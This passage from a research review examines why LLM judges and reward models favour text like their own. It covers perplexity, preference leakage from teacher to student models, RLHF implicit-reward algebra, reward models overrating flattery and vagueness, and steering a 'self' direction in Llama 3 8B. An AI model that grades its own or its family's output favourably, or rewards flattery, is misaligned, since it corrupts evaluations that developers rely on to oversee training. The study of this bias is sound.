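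The researchers then separated pairs that included the judge's own answer from pairs that did not. When the difference in perplexity was the same, all the judges except Dolly and StableLM chose their own answers about as often as they chose other models' answers. All six judges had lower average perplexity on their own answers than on others'.

If this is right, self-preference is a special case of a preference for familiar text. The judge overrates any text that is predictable to it, which usually includes its own. It should then overrate another author's answer just as much if that answer has equally low perplexity, and it should not overrate its own answer if that answer has unusually high perplexity.

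But Vicuna-7B and OASST-Pythia fit this explanation poorly. Their judgments tracked perplexity more closely than human judgments did, and they had lower perplexity on their own answers, yet they showed almost no self-preference on the bias metric. The explanation is also untested for GPT-4, the judge with the highest bias score.

Ratings of single texts show a similar pattern. Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024), in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, had GPT-4 rate news summaries by various other models. Summaries that GPT-4 gave 5 for coherence had an average perplexity of 5.34, and those it gave 2 averaged 8.15. When human experts gave the same scores, the averages were much closer, at 6.36 and 6.80. GPT-4's ratings also tracked the perplexity of the original news article, which it was not supposed to rate, while the experts' ratings did not. The researchers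 calculated perplexity with an older OpenAI model, so the figures only approximate how familiar the texts were to GPT-4.

*Likelihood-based Mitigation of Evaluation Bias in Large Language Models* (Ohi, Kaneko and colleagues, 2024) measured the correlation between a text's probability and how much a language model overrated it compared with human raters. On sentences generated from structured data, the correlation was 0.38 for GPT-3.5 and 0.17 for Llama 2 13B. GPT-3.5's correlation was stronger for relevance (0.43), which depends on the source data, than for fluency (0.26), even though predictable text might deserve extra credit for fluency.

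Perplexity explains only part of judges' preferences. In *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), the judge M-Prometheus-14B compared answers written in English and Chinese. Its preferences correlated with the difference in log-perplexity at about −0.3 to −0.4, or 9% to 16% of the variance. At the same perplexity difference, the judge chose an English answer more often when the alternative was in Chinese than when the alternative was also in English.

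Pombal and colleagues tested whether judges still favour their own answers when all the answers are familiar. For each of nine open judges, they took the quarter of answers with the lowest perplexity and recalculated how often the judge wrongly passed its own failed answers relative to those of unrelated models. This ratio should be close to 1 if familiarity explains all the self-preference. It was 0.94 on IFEval and 1.03 on HealthBench, but 1.48 on LiveCodeBench, so familiarity does not seem to explain all the bias on code. Familiarity could still account for some of the remaining bias, because a judge's own answers may have lower perplexity than the others even within that quarter.

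Chae and colleagues reject familiarity as a major cause, partly because the judges in their story experiment showed almost no bias toward their own selections. This is weak evidence, because the selections may have differed little in perplexity. Their stronger objection is that labels naming an author changed the scores of identical texts, which familiarity with the text cannot explain.

### Why perplexity does not point to instruction tuning

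Perplexity reflects all of a model's training, so even a strong link between perplexity and scores would not show that instruction tuning caused the bias. Wataoka and colleagues note that pretraining and later training on conversations both lower a model's perplexity on the texts used in training. They also suggest that high-perplexity texts may come from subjects the judge does not fully understand. If so, some of the apparent bias toward familiar text is poor judging.

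The tendency to score predictable text higher could come from pretraining. Instruction tuning might then only help the model follow the judging prompt well enough for the tendency to show. Ohi and colleagues left the effect of instruction tuning on this bias to future work.

Base models also leave a statistical signature in their text. *Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection* (2025) used a detector based on how surprising successive tokens are, which reached 97.33% accuracy on text from the OLMo 3 7B base model and 100% on some post-trained versions. So the low detection rates that Anand and colleagues found for base models don't mean that base-model text is statistically the same as human text. A base model may already have lower perplexity on its own writing than on a person's.

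To isolate the effect of tuning, researchers could tune copies of one base model on answers in different styles, then test whether each copy favours the style it learned. They could also tune different base models on the same answers and test whether their preferences converge.

### Style inherited from another model

A tuned model may also take on the style of another model that wrote its example answers. For example, *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) reports that OLMo 3 Instruct was instruction-tuned on about 2.2 million examples from sources that included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. If the familiarity account is right, OLMo should favour GPT-like answers when it judges, and GPT models should favour OLMo's.

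In *Preference Leakage* (2025), Li, Sun and colleagues tested whether judge models favour models trained on the judges' own answers. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 requests. The researchers tuned separate copies of Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-14B on each set of answers, starting from the base versions so that earlier tuning would not interfere. These "students" then answered the questions in two benchmarks, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0, and the three original models, or "teachers", judged the students' answers against each other.

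For students $i$ and $j$, let $w_{ij}$ be the rate at which student $i$ wins when student $j$'s teacher is the judge. Simplified, their preference leakage score is:

$$\text{PLS} = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{w_{ii}-w_{ij}}{w_{ii}+w_{ij}} + \frac{w_{jj}-w_{ji}}{w_{jj}+w_{ji}}\right]$$

If each teacher picks its own student 60% of the time and the other student 40% of the time, the score is 20%. If the teachers agree on how often each student wins, the score is zero.

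| Teachers, also the judges | Student | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | Mistral-7B | 28.7% | 18.4% | 23.6% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | Mistral-7B | −1.5% | 1.4% | −0.1% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | Mistral-7B | 13.1% | 19.8% | 16.4% |
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | Qwen2.5-14B | 37.1% | 18.6% | 27.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | Qwen2.5-14B | 1.0% | 2.3% | 1.7% |
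| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | Qwen2.5-14B | 25.4% | 18.4% | 21.9% |

Only the pairs that include Gemini show a substantial effect. GPT-4o and Llama may have similar preferences, or Gemini may be the only judge that strongly favours its own student. The score cannot distinguish between these explanations because it measures how far two judges disagree, without a gold judgment to show which is wrong.

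Further tests used the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, whose score was 23.6% with their teachers as judges. The score fell to 8.9% when the judges were the closely related GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and to 2.8% with the more distant GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro. When the Mistral students wrote the training answers for new Mistral models, the original teachers still favoured the models trained on their own students' answers, with scores of 19.3% on the same requests and 22.3% on different ones.

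The bias depended heavily on whether the student imitated the teacher's text. In a DPO version, where the teachers only chose between existing answers, the score fell to 5.2%. When the students saw four of a teacher's answers in the prompt but were not trained on them, the score was −2.7%. Mixing the teacher's answers with other data weakened the bias proportionally, and there was no clear share of teacher answers below which it vanished.

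The judges favoured their students' answers even though they could not reliably identify them. When asked to, they were correct between 29.8% and 53.2% of the time, around chance or below it. But a small classifier trained on the answers could tell the three students apart 82.4% of the time. In another experiment, a separate model rewrote the answers to remove particular features while keeping their meaning. For the GPT-4o and Gemini students, the score fell from 17.5% to 9.0% after changes to style, 9.8% after changes to format and 11.2% after changes to wording. The rewriting model has its own style, so these figures do not isolate each feature's contribution.

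Li and colleagues controlled which teacher each student model learned from, so their results support the claim that resembling a judge's writing can raise a text's score more strongly than a correlation would. But they varied only the students' tuning. The judges (GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama) stayed the same, and their preference for their own style could come from any stage of their training.

Work from 2026 is mixed on how widespread the effect is. *Mitigating Preference Leakage via Strict Estimator Separation for Normative Generative Ranking* (2026) used one judge's scores to train ranking models and a different judge to evaluate them. A model trained on the first judge's scores reached 0.577 out of 1 on a measure of ranking quality, while a second model trained to imitate it reached 0.771. The paper suggests this is because the first model had learned quirks of its judge that the second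 did not.

*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), a study of an AI dental hygiene coach, found no sign that a Claude judge favoured models trained on Claude-written data. The researchers tuned Qwen3-8B and Granite-4.1-8B on sets of 1,000 and 2,000 examples and on the full dataset. If Claude Sonnet 5.5 favoured the style in that data, its ratings should have risen relative to GPT-6.1 Sol's as the training set grew. No measure changed in the predicted direction for both models. However, 1,000 examples may be enough to pass on most of a style, in which case adding more would change little.

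## How could RLHF make a model favour text like its own?

Instruction tuning makes a style more probable without comparing answers. RLHF uses such comparisons, so the trained model's probabilities reflect the reward model's ranking. Anyone with the models from before and after RLHF can recover that ranking by comparing their probabilities. On average, the trained model's answers score higher on the recovered ranking than the earlier model's, whether or not they are better.

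RLHF could bias a model toward text like its own if the model judges text by the same preferences it was trained to satisfy. This could happen even if familiarity plays no part and the model cannot tell who wrote the text.

### The reward that training leaves behind

The RLHF objective weighs the reward model's score against drift from the starting model, with $\beta$ as the price of drift. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used this objective to train OpenAI models that summarise Reddit posts. For any one request $x$, the model that maximises it has a simple form. Take the starting model's probability for each answer, multiply it by $e^{r/\beta}$, and rescale so that the results sum to 1:

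$$p^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,p_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big), \qquad Z(x)=\sum_y p_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

To see why this is the optimum, solve the formula for $r$ and put the result back into the objective, which becomes

$$\beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta\,\|\,p^*\big).$$

The term with $Z$ does not depend on the model's parameters. The KL term is never negative and reaches zero only when $p_\theta = p^*$, so no other model does better than $p^*$. A one-point lead in reward multiplies an answer's odds by $e^{1/\beta}$, which is 2.7 at $\beta = 1$ and about 22,000 at $\beta = 0.1$.

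Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{p^*(y\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

The last term is the same for every answer to a given request, so it drops out when two answers compete. What remains is the implicit reward:

$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

DPO puts this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula in place of a reward model's score. An answer has a high implicit reward if training made it much more probable than it was at the start. The implicit reward only approximates the ranking in the training data, because training stops short of the optimum and the comparisons cover few of the possible answers.

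Now average the implicit reward over text from each model:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta}[\hat r] = \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}) \ge 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_{\text{ref}}}[\hat r] = -\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,p_\theta) \le 0$$

A trained model's implicit reward ranks the model's own text higher whenever training changed the model, even for the worse. If developers rewarded a model for misspelling every word, its implicit reward would rank misspelt answers above correct ones.

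In three runs, Stiennon and colleagues trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model against the same reward model with $\beta$ set to 0.10, 0.07 and 0.05, and measured divergences from the starting model of 3.8, 9.4 and 19.0. Multiplying each divergence by its $\beta$ gives mean implicit rewards of 0.38, 0.66 and 0.95 points. A divergence of 19 means that the model's summaries had typically become about 180 million times as probable as they were at the start, which is a factor of about 1.5 per token over a 48-token summary.

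### A taste for oneself or a shared taste?

The calculation compares a model only with its own starting point. To see what it implies about other writers, suppose a request has just three possible answers: a single line, a paragraph, and a list with headings. The reward model gives them 0, 1 and 2 points. The table shows how often the model writes each one at the start and at the optimum for two values of $\beta$.

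| Answer | Reward | Starting model | Trained at β = 1 | Trained at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single line | 0 | 50% | 17.9% | 3.7% |
| Paragraph | 1 | 30% | 29.2% | 16.3% |
| List with headings | 2 | 20% | 52.9% | 80.1% |
| Mean reward | | 0.70 | 1.35 | 1.76 |

The implicit reward of the model trained at $\beta = 1$ is −1.03 for the single line, −0.03 for the paragraph and 0.97 for the list. That model's own text averages 0.32 and the starting model's text averages −0.33, as the formulas require. But text from the model trained at $\beta = 0.5$ averages 0.74. The $\beta = 1$ model, which was trained more lightly, scores this text above its own because more of it is the kind that the reward model scores highly.

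The implicit reward depends on an answer's features, not on who wrote it, so people can benefit in the same way. A person who wrote the list 60% of the time and the paragraph otherwise would average 1.60 on the reward model's scale, which is also higher than the average for the model trained at $\beta = 1$.

Two models can each rank themselves first only if their rewards differ. Suppose another developer starts from the same model, also trains at $\beta = 1$, and uses a reward model that gives the paragraph 2 points and the list 1. The resulting model writes the paragraph 68% of the time. Each model would then favour itself, because it scores higher than the other on its own reward. The paragraph-writing model averages 1.53 on the new reward, compared with 1.11 for the list-writing model. On the original reward, the list-writing model averages 1.35 and the paragraph-writing model 1.01.

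RLHF should produce self-preference in the strict sense only to the extent that developers reward different things. Where their raters agree, it should give all assistants the same taste, and comparing many judges can measure how much of their taste is shared.

### From probabilities to a verdict

The argument so far does not show that a model's verdicts as a judge will follow its implicit reward. The implicit reward comes from the probability of writing an answer, while a judge reads two answers and writes a letter to name the better one. Nothing in the RLHF objective ties that letter to the implicit reward, so a model could write the list 80% of the time and still choose the paragraph when asked which is better. The judge also has no access to the starting model's probabilities when judging, so it could not compute the ratio even if training had rewarded it for that.

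Training a model to write in a certain style may also lead it to favour that style when it judges text, because the same parameters produce its answers and its verdicts. For example, if training strengthens an internal feature that leads the model to write headings, that feature may also respond to headings in text the model reads. This is plausible, but the algebra doesn't establish it.

Researchers could test the connection on any open model with a published starting checkpoint. They would compute the log-ratio for both answers in each pair, then check whether it predicts the verdict better than perplexity does. The two measures disagree most in lightly trained models. At $\beta = 4$, the model in the example still writes the single line most often, 41% of the time. The familiarity account therefore predicts that the model will favour the single line, but the model's implicit reward is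 still highest for the list.

### Do reward models prefer model-written text?

Reward models are easier to study because they output a score directly. *ReMoDetect* (Lee, Tack and Shin, 2024) used a small reward model from OpenAssistant, an open-source assistant project, to score stories that people had posted on Reddit and stories by GPT-4. Without further training, the model scored a randomly chosen GPT-4 story above a randomly chosen human one 92.8% of the time (an AUROC of 92.8%), where 50% would mean the scores favoured neither group.

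The separation was weaker on other material. Averaged over stories, news articles and answers to biomedical questions, the AUROC was 79.0% for GPT-4, 80.9% for Llama 3 70B and 64.1% for Gemini Pro. GPT-4's AUROC on stories was 92.8%, so the other two kinds of text must have averaged about 72%. At a threshold that only 1% of human texts would exceed, the reward model identified 16.7% of GPT-4's texts, which means the scores for human and GPT-4 texts overlap a great deal.

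Three larger reward models, built on Gemma and Llama 3, also scored stories by GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus above human ones. This is consistent with a shared preference, since different companies trained the two assistants separately, yet several reward models from outside those companies all favoured the assistants' stories.

Lee and colleagues attribute the high scores to preference training. They argue that developers optimise assistants for human approval, so the assistants end up with higher predicted approval than people. Their experiment compares finished assistants with people, so it does not isolate the effect of preference training. An assistant's text could already have scored highly after instruction tuning. They did test OLMo 7B-SFT, which had instruction tuning only, and detected its text with an AUROC of 94.1% to 99.2%. But they used a reward model that they had trained further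 to score ChatGPT's answers above human ones, so the result is weak evidence of how the original reward model would score that text.

Model-written stories may also be better. Lee and colleagues collected no human ratings of them, and there is evidence that raters can sincerely prefer model text. Stiennon and colleagues' labellers preferred summaries from the 1.3-billion-parameter RLHF model to human-written ones 61% of the time. For a 6.7-billion-parameter RLHF model, the rate was about 65% even after an adjustment for length. The human summaries came from the people who wrote the Reddit posts, who were not professional writers and were not trying to please labellers. A reward model that ranks such model text higher is correctly predicting its labellers' preferences.

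The same experiment provides some of the best evidence that the preference stage matters. The RLHF model's summaries were clearly preferred to the human ones, while a model ten times larger, trained only by supervised learning on human examples, beat the human summaries just 43% of the time.

### What had the reward model learned from?

A reward model might also favour model text because its training data favoured such text. OpenAssistant's model card, *Reward model trained from human feedback*, lists four sets of training comparisons, two of which are relevant here.

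One is the summary dataset from Stiennon and colleagues. About 28,000 of its roughly 65,000 comparisons set a human summary against a model's, and in about three-quarters of those, the model had received only supervised training. If the labels resemble the 43% result, human summaries won most of these comparisons, and any preference the reward model learned from them would have been for human text.

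The other is a synthetic set, on which the reward model picked the preferred answer 99.88% of the time. Its accuracy on the remaining three sets was between 61.57% and 71.47%. OpenAssistant suspects that some surface pattern distinguishes the preferred answers. If a stronger assistant wrote those answers, the reward model may have learned to treat that assistant's style as a sign of quality, which would have raised its scores for GPT-4's stories. The card does not identify the writers, so this explanation is unconfirmed.

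A cleaner experiment would train two reward models on versions of the same comparison data, one with every human-written answer removed and one in which human and model answers win equally often. If both still scored GPT-4's stories higher, an imbalance between human and model answers in the training data could not be the reason.

### A lean toward the reward model's own family

Reward models also differ in which assistant they favour. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained 120 reward models on top of Tülu 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models. They had reward models score answers from eight models to 977 requests. Because each reward model uses its own scale, the researchers converted the scores for each request to ranks.

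As with an own-model premium, the useful measure is the difference between judges. Reward models built on Tülu ranked Tülu's answers higher than reward models built on Llama or Qwen did, and those built on Llama and Qwen showed the same pattern with their own families' answers. Malik and colleagues call the preference slight but statistically significant.

Tülu 3 and Llama 3.1 Instruct start from the same Llama base model at each size, so pretraining can't explain why reward models built on them are biased in different directions. The difference must come from post-training, either of the underlying models or with the comparisons that Malik and colleagues added.

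To separate the effect of the starting model from that of the comparisons, they split the results by training data. Some reward models had learned from the comparisons used for Tülu 3, others from the Skywork collection. Those trained on the Tülu comparisons favoured Tülu's answers more, which makes sense because that data includes answers by Tülu's instruction-tuned model. But within each set of comparisons, reward models still favoured the family of the model they were built from. Both the starting model and the comparisons therefore seem to contribute.

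This evidence supports post-training as a cause of the bias, but it doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF. Malik and colleagues ran most of their early training experiments on the instruction-tuned version of Tülu, which had not yet gone through preference training. If those reward models already favour Tülu, instruction tuning is enough to start the bias. Comparing successive checkpoints, such as OLMo 3 before and after DPO, better separates the effects of each stage.

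Malik and colleagues also used their reward models for reinforcement learning on Tülu 3 8B, and those from the same lineage worked best. The instruction-tuned model started with an average of 54.1 on nine tasks. Training with sound Tülu-based reward models on familiar requests raised this to between 59.5 and 60.7. With reward models built on Llama 3.1 Instruct, it reached only 54.5 to 56.4, even though these had the highest benchmark scores. Malik and colleagues therefore recommend a reward model from the same lineage as the model being trained. Developers who follow this advice will use a reward model that favours its own family, which could keep that bias in place.

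This bias would affect training only if it gave a larger bonus to answers more typical of the model family. In reinforcement learning, all the competing answers to a request come from one model, so a fixed bonus for that model's text cancels out, just as $Z(x)$ did above. With a bonus that varied this way, training would favour the most typical answers and make the model's style more uniform.

### Typical text and human raters

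Raters may create a bonus for typical text themselves. Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias: when two answers are equally good, people tend to choose the one that reads more like what they are used to. If the starting model's log-probability stands in for typicality, the reward becomes

$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha\log p_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x),$$

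where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the answer's real merit and $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias. Inserting this into the formula for the optimal model gives

$$p^*(y\mid x) \propto p_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)}{\beta}\Big).$$

Any exponent above 1 makes common answers more common and rare answers rarer. Suppose the single line, the paragraph and the list are all equally good, and let $\alpha = \beta = 0.1$. Raters with this bias would choose the single line over the list 52% of the time, which a developer would hardly notice. But these values make the exponent 2, so the single line's share of the model's output rises from 50% to 66%, and the list's share falls from 20% to 11%.

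Entropy falls from 1.03 to 0.85 in this example. The model's own text becomes more predictable to it, which should lead to self-preference if the familiarity account is right. Typicality bias could also favour model text directly. A model's samples are usually more probable under that model than human text is, so a reward that includes $\alpha\log p_{\text{ref}}$ will tend to score them above equally good human text.

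It is hard to tell when a preference for typical text counts as a bias. Predictable prose can be easier to read, and a rater who rewards it for that reason is responding to a real merit. Holding a rating such as correctness constant does not solve this problem, since two equally correct answers can still differ in clarity.

### Features that reward models overrate

Rewriting an answer to add a particular feature allows a more controlled test. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) studied five features common in model-written text in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery of the user, and vagueness. For each feature, they took 100 questions and had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to exaggerate the feature, then rewrite the result to undo the exaggeration. They compared the two rewrites so that both versions carried the side effects of rewriting. Three people judged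 each pair, and the researchers used the majority judgment.

Four reward models, all trained on the Skywork comparisons, disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases, and in more than half of cases for jargon and vagueness. They scored the list higher 89.5% of the time and the longer answer higher 60.1% of the time. Across the features, the correlation between having more of a feature and winning was 0.36 for the reward models and −0.12 for the human raters, who slightly preferred answers with less of it.

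Some of the disagreement is noise in the human verdicts. In the summary experiment by Stiennon and colleagues, labellers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. But noise can't explain why the two correlations have opposite signs. The disagreement was also uneven, at only about 15% for lists, which both people and the reward models favoured.

When GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet acted as judges, they showed some of the same preferences. They chose the flattering answer roughly 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about 50% of the time. This result measures the models' verdicts rather than the probabilities they assign to text. It shows that a model's verdicts, as well as its writing, can favour features common in assistant prose, but it doesn't show which stage of training is responsible.

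Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of the Skywork comparisons to find the source of the reward models' preferences. When only one answer had a list, it was the preferred answer 65.5% of the time; for jargon, the figure was 54.4%. Although the imbalance for jargon is small, the trained reward models' preferences about jargon differed from people's in more than half of cases. This suggests that a reward model can learn a strong preference from a weak pattern in its data.

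To test whether changing the training data would change the reward models' preferences, the researchers took comparisons in which neither answer had a given feature, had GPT-4o add the feature to the losing answer, and trained the models on the new pairs. Overall disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. It fell by 22.8 points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length. But it rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery, because the models had not been overrating those features and the new pairs made them underrate them. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, barely changed.

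The retraining shows that comparisons can shift a reward model's preferences without much effect on its general accuracy. It is weaker evidence about where those preferences came from, because counterexamples can suppress a preference of any origin. GPT-4o also wrote both versions of every answer, so the experiment did not vary authorship. If reward models overrate jargon and vagueness, they will overrate assistants that produce a lot of both, but they should equally overrate people who write that way.

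### When models supply the labels

Human raters provide at least some correction. Stiennon and colleagues collected comparisons in batches, and later batches included summaries from models trained against earlier reward models. If a model had learned to exploit a reward model's quirks, raters could mark its summaries down, and the next reward model could learn from those comparisons.

That check is weaker when another model supplies the labels. GPT-4o, for example, judged all of the roughly 270,000 comparisons used for Tülu 3's preference training.

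The same algebra shows how a small bias could grow. Suppose the labelling model adds a bonus $b$ to answers in its own style, and a reward model learns this bonus exactly. The optimal model then multiplies the odds of the favoured style by $e^{b/\beta}$. With $b = 0.1$, the labeller picks its own style over an equally good alternative 52.5% of the time. At $\beta = 0.1$, a model that initially used both styles equally often would end up using the favoured one 73% of the time. If developers repeated the process with the same labeller, starting each round from the previous round's model, the share would be 88% after two rounds and 95% after three.

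That is a worst case, because it assumes that the reward model learns the bonus perfectly, that training reaches the optimum, and that no difference in real quality offsets the bonus. It also assumes that the labeller stays the same. If the trained model became the labeller, the outcome would depend on whether writing more in a style makes a model judge that style more favourably, which we can't determine from the algebra alone.

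The preference leakage experiments by Li and colleagues suggest that training on preference labels passes on less of the bias than imitation does. However, the experiments used a single round of DPO, which may understate the effect of repeated rounds.

Self-refinement is a faster version of the loop. A model writes a draft, criticises it and revises it, sometimes for several rounds, with no change to its parameters. *Pride and Prejudice* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) compared models' scores for their own drafts with outside measures of quality, on tasks that included translation and mathematical reasoning. The revisions became more fluent, but the models also overestimated their own output more. Larger models and accurate outside feedback reduced the problem.

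Overestimation can grow even if a model does not favour its own text, because any procedure that keeps the highest-scoring draft tends to keep drafts whose scores are too high by chance. Suppose every draft is equally good and each score is equally likely to be one point too high or one point too low. The best-scoring of two drafts is then overrated by half a point on average, and the best of three by three-quarters of a point, no matter who wrote them. To separate this effect from self-preference, researchers would need to have the same model select among another model's drafts as well, and count only the extra overestimation on its own drafts as self-preference.

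## How does a trained model identify its own writing?

A model acting as a judge can favour familiar text, or the kind of text its training rewarded, without identifying it as its own. But it might also identify its own writing and rate it higher for that reason. This would require self-recognition, the ability to tell one's own output from text by others. If post-training causes the bias in this way, it must create or strengthen that ability.

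The most detailed account of how self-recognition works comes from one small model. Ackerman and Panickssery (2024), in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, tested two versions of Llama 3 8B: the base model and the chat model that Meta post-trained from it. They then looked inside the chat model for the source of its answers. (This is Nina Panickssery; Arjun Panickssery led the news-summary study described earlier.)

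### What Llama 3 8B could recognise

The researchers used four datasets of human text. CNN contains highlights of news articles, XSUM contains one-sentence summaries of BBC articles, and DOLLY contains answers based on Wikipedia passages. SAD contains passages from sources such as Reddit and the EU's AI Act, which models had to continue. Llama wrote its own version of each text, and other models wrote versions for some of the datasets.

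In the paired test, the model received its own text and another author's, along with the source and the instructions, and answered "1" or "2" to identify its own. Each pair appeared in both orders. The chat model picked its own text over the human's more often than chance on all four datasets. On the three summary datasets, it could also distinguish its text from other models' text.

Much of this success came from text length. On CNN and XSUM, the chat model's texts were typically 1.5 times as long as the human ones, and it tended to identify the longer text as its own. After the researchers cut all the texts to the same length, the chat model could mostly no longer tell its text from other assistants' text. It could still tell its text from human text, though less accurately on most datasets. Its accuracy rose on DOLLY, where the human answers had been longer and length had misled it.

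The base model also used length on CNN and XSUM, but it attributed the longer texts to the other author, even though its own were longer. Ackerman and Panickssery suggest that the chat model's use of length may reflect real knowledge of what its answers look like.

In the single-text test, the model saw one text and answered yes or no. The researchers counted how often "Yes" was more probable after the model's own text than after the human's, so chance is 50%. This measure works even if the model answers yes, or no, to almost everything.

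| Dataset | Chat model | Base model | Chat model, without source or instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 57.2% | 50.0% | 53.2% |
| XSUM | 61.0% | 50.3% | 40.6% |
| DOLLY | 52.3% | 49.5% | 52.2% |
| SAD | 65.8% | 48.5% | 65.6% |

When given the source and instructions, the chat model had statistically significant results on every dataset except DOLLY. The reported p-values imply about 400 comparisons per dataset, which gives a margin of error of about five percentage points, so the test could have missed a slight ability in the base model. The chat model's ability was also modest, since even on SAD it gave the human text the higher probability in about a third of comparisons.

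The last column shows that the model used different cues on different datasets. On SAD, where the texts were about 400 tokens long, removing the context made no difference, so the model could recognize its writing from the text alone. On XSUM, where each text was a single sentence, accuracy without context fell below chance. The model had probably been relying on how the sentence related to the article, such as which facts it included.

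Perplexity would have been an excellent cue on SAD, where the model's own text had lower perplexity than the human text in 99% of pairs, but the chat model barely used it. Across all datasets and authors, the correlation between relative perplexity and the model's answers in the paired test was at most 0.16. It usually had the wrong sign, with the model slightly more likely to claim the less predictable text. The familiarity account therefore explains recognition in this model poorly. It could still explain ratings, since a model might judge quality by familiarity and authorship by something else.

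### Finding a "self" direction

As a model reads, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations, which each layer updates in turn. Some properties of a text each correspond to a direction in the space of these numbers. The more strongly a text has the property, the further its activations lie along that direction. Ackerman and Panickssery looked for a direction that separates "I wrote this" from "someone else wrote this".

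They started with 734 pairs of texts, one by the chat model and one by a person, that the model had judged correctly and confidently in the single-text test. They asked about each text again with a two-choice question, whose answers were phrases such as "Me" and "Someone else". Each phrase appeared equally often as answer A and answer B. They kept the 290 pairs in which the model got both texts right. At each layer, and for each of the last ten tokens, they averaged the activations across all the model's texts and across all the human ones, then took the difference:

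$$d = \bar h_{\text{own}} - \bar h_{\text{human}}$$

This difference might partly reflect the wording of the answers. To remove that part, they built a second direction $n$, scaled to length 1, from simple prompts that asked the model to output "A" or "B", "Yes" or "No", or words such as "I" and "she". They then subtracted the part of $d$ that lies along $n$:

$$v = d - (d\cdot n)\,n$$

The last token before the model's answer looked the most promising. The direction there was interpreted with the tuned lens, a tool that translates activations from a middle layer into the words they make more likely. The positive end of the direction corresponded to words such as "my", "I" and "match", and the negative end to "their", "different" and "other".

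The next step was steering, which replaces the activations $h$ with $h + \alpha v$ while the model runs, where $v$ is the direction, scaled to length 1, and $\alpha$ is the strength. At strengths of 3 to 6 in layers 14 to 16 of the model's 32, the model claimed to have written every text. Steering in the opposite direction made it deny writing any of them. Stronger steering worked less well. At a strength of 10 in layer 16, the model claimed about 80% of human texts, compared with about 35% without steering.

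Steering also affected open-ended answers. The researchers gave the model a news passage about election lawsuits and asked who had written it. Steering changed the answer from suggesting a journalist to claiming that the model itself had written the passage.

To check whether steering simply made the model more agreeable, the researchers steered it during an unrelated yes-or-no task about recognising names. Positive steering in layer 16 had no effect, and negative steering had a modest effect at high strengths. The direction is therefore not a general push toward "yes", but it represents more than authorship. The steered model chose "I am" when asked who is Optimus Prime, a humanoid robot by Tesla. When steered hard enough to break its output, the model repeated "I am good" over and over, and the researchers concluded that the direction partly represents "good".

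This may be linked to self-preference, because a model that represents "mine" and "good" together might rate a text higher if it classifies the text as its own. But Ackerman and Panickssery did not ask the model which texts it preferred, so their experiment can't show whether that happens.

To test whether the model uses the direction without steering, they removed the component of $h$ along $v$ by replacing $h$ with $h - (h\cdot v)\,v$. Doing this in layer 16 at the point where the model answers reduced the share of texts it claimed from about 50% to under 30% on three datasets. It had no effect on the unrelated tasks or on the base model, so the chat model's claims of authorship depend partly on this direction. The drop did not depend on who had written the text, so it shows that the model became less inclined to claim texts, not that it became worse at telling them apart.

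It is also unclear what the direction represents, because the researchers built it only from pairs that the model classified correctly. Whenever a text in these pairs was the model's own, the model was also about to answer "me". The direction could therefore represent the upcoming answer rather than anything the model detected in the text.

In a further experiment, the researchers added the direction only to the tokens of the text being judged, not to the answer position, a technique they call coloring. The model became more likely to claim a text as its own when the text was colored toward "self", and in the paired test it switched its choice as intended. This suggests that the direction can affect how the model reads a text. But later layers can carry information from the text to the answer position, so coloring may also steer the answer indirectly.

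Deleting the direction from the text tokens had only a small effect. In the single-text test, it lowered the probability of the correct answer in 56% of trials on SAD and 58% on a new set of questions and answers from Quora. With no effect, both figures would be 50%. The model must therefore rely mostly on information outside this direction to distinguish texts.

### From style to a claim of authorship

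Ackerman and Panickssery conclude that recognition happens in two parts. In layers 4 to 6, the model's own text activates the "self" direction more than human text does. This happens in the base model too, and even when the prompt contains no question about authorship. The texts that activate the direction most are cheerful and conversational, including advice to take things one step at a time and praise for people who donate socks. Those that activate it least include irritable forum comments and technical abstracts. These early layers seem to respond to assistant-like style.

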